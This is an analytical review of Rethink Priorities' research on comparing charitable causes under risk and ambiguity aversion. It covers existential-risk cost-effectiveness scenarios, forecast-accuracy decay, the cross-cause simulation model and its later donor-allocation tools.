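The table gives the order of magnitude of each project's value per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units, and a score of −5 means a loss of more than 100,000. Some columns apply the same theory with different degrees of ambiguity aversion. Units can differ between columns, so scores are most informative when compared within a column. The two columns for difference-making and the two for avoiding the worst outcomes use moderate risk aversion.

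| Project | Expected value | Difference-making, by rank | Difference-making, by size (WLU) | Expected difference, mild ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, strong ambiguity aversion | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, strong ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-term risky | 5 | −5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
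| Long-term conservative | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Near-term risky | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Near-term conservative | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Road safety laws | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The long-term risky project goes from the best option to the worst. Cage-free campaigns lose only one point, because hens are very likely sentient and each dollar helps many of them. Their value turns negative only at the highest level of aversion Duffy tried under weighted-linear utility. Difference-making aversion also reorders projects within a cause. Low to moderate levels cut the value of the road safety campaign by at least half relative to malaria nets, though the two are about equal in expected value.

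Conservative existential-risk projects remain acceptable only when difference-making risk aversion is slight. Under the rank-based theory, a donor who needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain would reject all four existential-risk projects.

That verdict assumes that a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. One reader called this a non-starter because nobody can know whether a given action prevented extinction, and a donor has to decide beforehand, based on probabilities. Duffy's "expected difference" columns avoid this objection by counting a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit in itself. A donor can still be averse to ambiguity about how much the project reduces the risk, or whether it increases the risk instead. The long-term conservative project then keeps its score of 4 even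 under strong aversion, while the risky one falls to 3 under mild aversion and −5 under strong. For projects that probably work and seldom backfire, the definition of "making a difference" therefore matters more than the degree of caution.

A donor's wish to avoid the worst outcomes favours existential-risk work more, unless the donor is also strongly averse to ambiguity. But the worst states in Duffy's model combine only three possible evils: immense suffering among hens, immense suffering among shrimp, and the loss of humanity's future. The model leaves out states in which humanity survives but the future is terrible. If a donor thinks such a future is possible and worse than extinction, the wish to avoid the worst could count against helping humanity survive.

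### Counting only the next few generations

People often argue that the case for existential-risk work needs no speculation about the far future, because a catastrophe would be bad enough for people now alive, their children and their grandchildren. Duffy's second report tests this "common-sense case" by valuing human lives over the next 120 to 180 years and nothing later. She expects her grandchildren to die in roughly 120 years, and her great-great-grandchildren might die in roughly 180.

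She models twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. They vary in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much harm it does if it backfires, and how much it reduces the risk if it succeeds. Five of them show the range.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points cut per $1 billion if successful | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
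|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |

A rough calculation reproduces these results. Eight billion people living for 150 years make 1.2 trillion years of life. In scenario 4, spending $1 billion saves an expected 0.016% of that, or 192 million years, which is 192 years per $1,000.

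The Against Malaria Foundation averts about 19 DALYs per $1,000, so an existential-risk project has to cut the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective. Scenario 4 just about reaches that level. Duffy considers scenario 4 plausible, though not conservative, and scenario 7 possible. She considers scenario 11 implausible because it lies far outside even optimistic estimates by people who work on existential risk. The common-sense case can therefore put existential-risk work well ahead of malaria nets, but only for a donor who believes that such projects are fairly effective.

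Animal welfare is harder to beat. With welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities' estimates, cage-free campaigns avert 1,132 DALYs per $1,000, and only scenario 11 is more than ten times as cost-effective. If hens' welfare range is instead between 0.01 and 0.04, the campaigns avert only 73, which makes scenario 7 nearly twelve times as cost-effective and scenario 4 between two and three times. The estimate for the ammonia project is even more sensitive to welfare ranges, dropping from 1,471 to 18.5 when Duffy lowers shrimps' range to between 0.001 and 0.01.

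Scenarios with nearly equal expected value can rank differently under risk aversion. Scenarios 7 and 9 differ by less than 5% in expected DALYs averted, but the intervention in scenario 9 has an 80% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 45% chance of raising the risk. Even slight difference-making risk aversion makes it worse than doing nothing. Scenario 7 remains better than doing nothing under small to moderate difference-making risk aversion. If a lower probability of catastrophe counts as a benefit, scenario 7 also ranks above malaria nets under strong ambiguity aversion.

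### Which way the guesses lean

No experiment measures how many basis points of existential risk $1 billion would remove, so the existential-risk figures depend on an assumed level of effectiveness. Several of Duffy's assumptions favour existential-risk work. Every scenario has a positive expected effect, a project that backfires never does more harm than a success would do good, and even the pessimistic scenarios give a $100 million project a 20% chance of changing the risk at all.

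Other assumptions favour the alternatives. Duffy assumes that global health and animal projects have little downside, that pleasure and pain are the right measure of welfare, and that cage-free campaigns have become only 20% to 60% less cost-effective since 2019. The ammonia project has no budget or track record, so she assumes it has the same cost and chance of success as the stunning project.

The model leaves out some factors that could push the results either way. It has no diminishing returns, which matters for a donor with $100 million to spend. It also ignores when a catastrophe would strike, though one halfway through the period would destroy only half as many years of life as one at the start. The model omits side effects too. One reader estimated that harm to the farmed animals eaten by people saved by the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, offsets about 9% of those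 charities' benefit. Another reader objected to using DALYs as the unit, because their weights have measured health rather than wellbeing since 2010.

### What governments should pay

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman also leave the far future aside, but ask how much governments should spend. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, based on what citizens would pay for their own safety, already justifies spending far more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. In their main example, the United States spends less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, the spending saves an expected 330,000 lives, at about $1.2 million each. US agencies routinely approve safety measures that cost several times as much per life saved.

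In Duffy's terms, this programme cuts the risk by 0.025 basis points per $1 billion, a sixtieth of what a project needs to be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. The two results are compatible, because the malaria charity averts a DALY for about $50, far less than rich countries pay to protect their own citizens. The programme can therefore be very good value for a government but a poor choice for a donor who is free to help anyone. However, Thornley and Shulman's figures are minimums, and a donor might find cheaper opportunities than a government-sized programme offers.

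### Is it reasonable to care about one's own difference?

Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2022) argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. Suppose the world will contain 10 units of value if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 units either way, so the world ends up with 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails, so the world ends up with 10 or 30. Both options give a 50% chance of 10 units, but the other outcome is 20 under A and 30 under B, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. A donor who squares probabilities and looks only at her own contribution values A at 10 and B at 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, so she chooses A.

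Greaves and her co-authors suspect that such a donor really wants to give her own life meaning. Clatterbuck replies that we have the same attitude to other people's choices. If a philanthropist called Jane moved millions from malnourished children to farmed insects with a 1% chance of being sentient, we might protest that she was almost certainly wasting the money, even though the meaning of our own lives isn't at stake. This example shows that the attitude isn't purely self-regarding, but it doesn't show that the attitude is benevolent.

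Clatterbuck returned to the problem in 2024. One practical defence is that a donor can estimate what her gift adds to the world but has no idea how much value the world contains, so she might use the difference she makes as a guide. She can avoid some of the bad cases. The other option cannot dominate her preferred one in the way that B dominates A if the rest of the world's value doesn't depend on what determines her payoff and her preferred option has the better worst result. Clatterbuck thinks that choosing malaria nets over existential-risk work probably meets both conditions.

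Clatterbuck's other defences treat difference-making as valuable in itself. Many people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home by luck, which suggests that causing an outcome matters morally. Many also prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total happiness, so improvement itself might be valuable. She offers none of these arguments as decisive. A reader raised the case of someone who pushes a paramedic aside to save the patient less competently himself. Clatterbuck conceded that this is a very difficult objection, and suggested valuing that someone makes a difference, rather than that one makes it oneself.

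She also describes a broader dilemma for risk aversion. If you include the value of the whole world in your calculation, your gift is so small by comparison that you should act almost like an expected-value maximiser. If you leave it out, you are open to choices like A over B. The practical defence leaves out the rest of the world, so it has this second problem.

### Risk aversion about lives

Some readers doubted that risk aversion makes sense when saving lives. In economics, people usually avoid gambles with money because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. The thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first, so this reason doesn't apply to lives. Buchak's theory has a different basis. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, she observes that a donor who doesn't know which option will do the most good must choose between gambles, and maximising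 expected utility is only one way to rank them.

Diminishing returns also don't seem to explain every cautious choice. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of assigning utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility.

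Defenders of expected utility can respond by counting feelings such as regret as part of the outcome. In a comment on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a reader considers Sheila, a birdwatcher who passes up the nature reserve with the better expected result. If she would bitterly regret going there and seeing no birds, that regret lowers the expected utility of going, and her cautious choice maximises expected utility. This explanation works for a day out, but it would be odd for a donor to let her own possible regret outweigh other people's lives. Allais's example shows that people's choices depart from the standard theory, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

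A donor who accepts difference-making aversion still has to decide whose difference counts. Clatterbuck imagines Shane, who won't spend money on shrimp if they have a 10% chance of being sentient, but might divide it between five species that each have that chance. If the chances are independent, he has about a 41% chance of helping at least one sentient species (she gives 50%). If sentience in invertebrates has a common origin, the chances are correlated and dividing the money helps much less. The same reasoning applies to a community of donors. A single grant to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly change nothing, but thousands of independent grants are more likely to include one that makes a difference, so a donor who cares about the community's difference can take more risks than one who cares only about her own.

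## Field data on long-range effects and the cross-cause model

Duffy had to assume how effective existential-risk projects are. Bernard's second report, *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, is the only one in the sequence to use field data. He asks how quickly forecasts of a project's effects lose accuracy over longer horizons, and how much weight a donor should therefore give to forecasts about the distant future.

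### Forecasting eight trials

Bernard used eight randomised trials from development economics, which followed people for five to 20 years. The trials tested conditional cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, grants and an HIV course in Kenya, deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, and an anti-poverty programme in India.

Bernard made the forecasts with a statistical method called the surrogate index. It uses a separate dataset, with early and late outcomes for the same people, to fit a model that predicts late outcomes from early ones. Given a trial's early results, the model predicts late outcomes for the people who received help and for those who didn't. The difference between the two predictions is the forecast effect. Because the trials went on for years, he could compare each forecast with the effect researchers eventually measured.

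He expressed all effects in standard deviations so that income and body weight could be measured on the same scale. The forecasts were too low by 0.047 standard deviations on average, so he added that amount to each. The average squared error after this correction is the variance, or noise, of the forecasts.

Bernard compared forecasts of the same outcome, because comparing short forecasts with long ones could mislead if the long ones concern easier questions. For example, the ten-year effect of deworming on income can be predicted from two years of data, which is an eight-year forecast, or from six years of data, which is a four-year forecast. Rethink Priorities reports that the noise in these comparisons grew by only 0.0009 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the trials don't establish that noise grows.

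### How far to trust a distant forecast

A Bayesian combines a new estimate, or "signal", with a prior, which is what she believed before she saw it. The noisier the signal, the closer she stays to the prior. If both follow normal distributions, the weight on the signal is

prior variance ÷ (prior variance + signal variance).

If the prior and the signal both have a variance of 1, the signal gets a weight of 0.5. If the signal's variance rises to 4, its weight drops to 0.2. Bernard sets the prior's average at zero, reasoning that a project picked at random probably does nothing, so an estimated benefit of 100 units shrinks to 50 in the first case and 20 in the second.

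He sets the prior's variance at 0.054, the variance of the true effects in the trials, and makes what he calls the "heroic assumption" that noise keeps growing by 0.0009 a year. The weight on a forecast then falls to a half after about 60 years, 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. (The report's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the last two, which don't fit its own inputs.) Under other assumptions about the noise, the weight falls to 10% after anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years. All but one of these alternatives, a case in which growth slows down, have noise growing faster than in the central estimate, although the confidence interval extends as far below that estimate as above it.

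A commenter on Malde's review of the sequence called the fixed prior the most questionable assumption. If you know nothing about a project, you may be less sure of its effects in 1,000 years than of its effects next year, so the prior should widen too. If both variances are 4, the weight is 0.5 again, and the distant forecast counts for as much as the near one. A commenter on Bernard's report argued that the prior should instead narrow, making the discount steeper, because without special information you should expect an action to matter more in ten years than in ten million. Bernard agreed that priors need more work but wasn't sure that the point was crucial. His data can't settle the disagreement because he estimated a single spread of true effects, not how that spread changes over time.

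Malde also doubts that the results generalise beyond development trials, and Bernard has similar worries. Researchers may be more likely to follow up trials with large early effects, which might make long-run results look easier to predict than they are. The 561-year figure also requires extrapolating to 28 times the length of the longest trial. And existential-risk work usually aims to get humanity through a dangerous period into a stable one, which is unlike trying to raise someone's income for decades. Bernard replies that the model can still represent such work as a stream of value, since it makes survival slightly more likely in every later year. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that forecasts about survival lose accuracy at the same rate as forecasts about deworming.

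Even taken at face value, his discount has a limited effect. It would reduce a constant benefit lasting a million years to the equivalent of about 600 years. But over long periods, a forecast ten times as distant still gets a tenth of the weight. Under Muñoz Morán's cubic growth, value rises a thousandfold over that tenfold increase in time, so the far future still dominates unless the noise grows along with the value.

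### How the cross-cause model works

Bernard wanted readers to apply this reasoning to the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM), an online tool that Rethink Priorities released with the sequence. In his overview, Derek Shiller presents the tool as a way to explore assumptions, not as a source of final verdicts.

For each uncertain input, such as the number of hens a campaign will reach, the user chooses a probability distribution or accepts the default. The program then draws 150,000 independent sets of values. For each set, it also picks at random whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, so the results show how often the money achieves nothing. Multiplying every benefit by the chance of success would give the same average but hide this information. The program reports the results in DALYs averted per $1,000.

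For existential risk, users can set a yearly probability of extinction for each of several future eras. The model assumes that a project raises or lowers this risk for a few decades at most. In most samples the project makes no difference, because no catastrophe would have happened or because one happens anyway. In a few, humanity survives when it would otherwise have died out, or dies out because the project backfired. The model counts the years of human life gained or lost, including those from catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction.

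By default, the cross-cause model covers 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support. Users who extend the period can let humanity settle other stars at a constant speed in every direction, so the settled volume grows with the cube of time. They can also change the density of stars and the population around each one.

A separate module estimates the value of research that might find a better project. It multiplies the improvement by the amount of money that would move to the better project, allows for the chance that the research fails or that donors ignore it, and subtracts the good that the research budget could have done directly.

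One reader ran the model with its default settings and got 21 DALYs per $1,000 for GiveWell's funding threshold, 714 for cage-free campaigns, 1,611 for a very large project on AI misalignment and about 269,000 for a small one on AI misuse. Shiller answered that people should put "very little trust" in the default settings. The team had hoped to offer authoritative numbers but couldn't agree on them.

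### Why the average changes sign

Given a long future and inputs the team finds plausible, existential-risk projects have by far the highest expected value. This result depends far more on the date of extinction and the speed of expansion into space than on the value of each individual life. If a user allows almost any chance of rapid expansion, even a very small one, existential-risk work looks extremely cost-effective, a pattern critics call fanaticism.

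Yet 150,000 samples are too few to measure this value. The average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settles only after billions of samples. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, the probability that 150,000 samples contain no success is (1 − 0.000001)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A run with exactly one success makes the project look almost seven times as likely to succeed as it is. A billion samples would contain about 1,000 successes.

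The average changes sign between runs because projects can backfire. When a few enormous outcomes outweigh all the others, the most extreme one determines whether the average is positive. Shiller explained that if a quarter of a project's effects are harmful, about a quarter of runs might have a negative average.

These swings come from the method of calculation and don't show that the expected value is undefined or close to zero. One commenter suggested simulating the value of avoiding extinction separately, then multiplying it by the project's effect on the probability of extinction. Another asked why the team didn't calculate the result directly. Shiller replied that simulation lets the team change the model freely, though they were working on more direct methods. Michael Dickens, who had helped build the tool, later wrote code for such methods in his spare time, but said that refitting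 the whole model would take a long time. Better methods would make the average more stable without making a single project's outcome more predictable.

### What the model leaves out

Rethink Priorities acknowledges several limits of its model. The model draws each input independently, although some are probably related. If a higher chance of backfiring tended to go with faster settlement of space, existential-risk work might have a hugely negative expected value. The tails of the distributions matter a great deal but are partly arbitrary. Even for fairly ordinary projects, results too rare to fit on the charts could make up a large share of the expected value. Changing the inputs also can't account for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

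One user objected that the default of 1,000 years is far too short for anyone who cares about the whole future and several times too long for the common-sense case. A team member replied that it was a compromise between colleagues who disagreed. Zach Stein-Perlman feared that the tool would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰ because it takes too little account of what an advanced civilisation could do with the resources of space. Shiller agreed that the model lacks a detailed account of the far future and probably underestimates its value, but pointed out that users can raise the speed of expansion and the population per star. Another user replied to Stein-Perlman that a future of 10⁷⁰ lives, at today's population, would require an extinction risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century.

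The model also compares causes unevenly, because it includes the far-future effects of existential-risk work but leaves out any long-run effects of malaria nets or cage-free campaigns. Saving lives or speeding up economic growth might change the risk of extinction slightly, and most existential-risk projects also change it only slightly. Shiller said that adding side effects would make the results depend even more on the team's guesses. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but a large gap between the causes may then partly reflect which effects the team chose to count.

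One critic thought the default for the large AI project was too pessimistic, since it assumes that spending at least $8 billion has less than a 3% chance of having any effect. Shiller doubted that money alone could solve the technical and political problems. He conceded that so much money might well be more likely to have an effect, but with a lower chance that the effect would be good.

### Deciding without a settled theory

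Davis and Wildeford, then co-CEOs of Rethink Priorities, announced that the organisation would keep calculating expected value but would also apply the two theories of risk aversion in Duffy's simulations. They thought that most people in effective altruism already depart from pure expected value maximisation by ignoring very small probabilities. But any cut-off treats nearly equal probabilities very differently. A chance of one in 100 billion might be ignored, while a chance larger by a ten-millionth of that amount could determine the decision if the payoff were big enough.

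Every theory they considered requires rejecting something plausible, so they argued that you would need to be perhaps 90% confident in one theory, or in several that agree, before you could ignore the others. Suppose you give pure expected value maximisation a 50% chance of being right and, if it is wrong, give ignoring tiny probabilities a 50% chance. That still leaves a 25% chance that some other theory is right.

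They also promised to quantify more of their judgements and to adopt an explicit procedure for group decisions, such as a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. Their rule of thumb was to look for options that do well under several theories and otherwise to spread resources between reasonable approaches. This rule includes no method for combining theories that disagree.

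### From comparing causes to dividing a budget

In 2024 Rethink Priorities followed CURVE with the CRAFT sequence, which included two tools for donors. The Portfolio Builder helps a donor divide a budget between causes, and the Moral Parliament helps a donor who is torn between moral views combine them into one decision. Rethink Priorities says both sequences are foundations of two products it announced in May 2026. The Donor Compass is a quiz that suggests how to divide money based on a user's moral and empirical beliefs. The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and passes them to existing funds in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Its first distribution exceeded $700,000.

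The fund's method keeps CURVE's simulations, its common scale for different causes and its attention to risk. It also keeps Clatterbuck's distinction between an animal that may feel nothing and one that certainly feels less than a human. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that helping a chicken is a gamble if it has a 50% chance of feeling pain, but not if it certainly suffers half as much as a human.

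The main change is that the model now produces a recommended split of a budget, assumed to be $200 million, instead of only scoring projects. It allocates the money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives more, so it includes the diminishing returns that Duffy's simulations lacked. At launch, it used nine methods to combine the preferences of 14 "worldviews", each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and concern for the future. The current version uses six methods.

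Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the choices matter. In its example, a donor cares only about humans and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of full weight. The table shows the scores if the donor is risk-neutral and if they discount the most optimistic 2.5% of simulated results.

| Fund | Risk-neutral | Sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
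| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview (nuclear weapons) | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview (AI) | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The risk-neutral donor gives the first $10 million to biosecurity, and the sceptical donor gives it to GiveWell. The walkthrough attributes the negative scores to a slightly harmful most likely outcome. But the sceptical setting trims the best results and not the worst, which could make the average negative even if the most likely outcome were no effect. A donor who distrusts extremely bad results as well as extremely good ones would need a different setting.

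If you give the sceptical view 80% credence and the risk-neutral view 20%, you could divide the money in those proportions and spend each share on the option that view favours. GiveWell would then get $8 million and biosecurity $2 million. If you instead average the scores, as in Malde's method, biosecurity gets everything. On the figures in the table, this holds whenever your credence in the risk-neutral view is above about 4.4%. The choice of method can therefore matter more than a large change in your confidence in either view.

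### Existential risk in the new model

The fund's model assumes a time of perils. In the comments on the launch, Duffy said this assumption keeps the calculations tractable and reflects a common view among people who work on catastrophic risk. She acknowledged that risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly, and hoped to add other paths. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to effects more than 100 years away. This stops the far future from determining the whole allocation, but that depends on the credences the team chose.

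One reader questioned giving 46% of the money to animal welfare when AI might soon make today's charities irrelevant. Davis replied that the model already cut the value of work outside AI by 40%, a figure he chose after informally asking several people. Raising the cut to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI safety, which he attributed to interactions between attitudes to risk, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and the methods of combining worldviews. Catastrophic-risk work as a whole would get less, probably because the cut also applied to work on biological and nuclear risks. The current version lets users set a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if they expect AI to make that fund's work more effective. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among the catastrophic-risk funds than in its other divisions, because the relative danger from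 AI, pandemics and nuclear war is uncertain.

Another reader worried that many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risk and none seemed to specialise in global health. Davis answered that the project's leader had begun as a global health researcher, that specialists in every cause had given feedback, and that publishing the assumptions lets critics identify particular mistakes. The organisation also discloses that it has received grants from some of the bodies whose funds it recommends. As with the CCM, critics can inspect the model's inputs but not the effects it omits, which still include side effects such as changes in the number of insects living in farmland.

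Duffy said that the team might add a discount like Bernard's for each future year, though she had no good intuition about its size beyond 500 years. The current model has one factor for effects that fade and another for effects whose direction nobody can judge, but within each worldview, each factor has a single value for everything after year 500. Bernard's discount alone wouldn't change the risk-neutral ranking. The model puts the far-future value at stake at around 10³² years of life. Even in Bernard's steepest case, a forecast a billion years ahead keeps a weight of about two in a trillion. Applying that weight to the whole amount would still leave about 10²⁰ years, compared with a score of about 20,000 for GiveWell.
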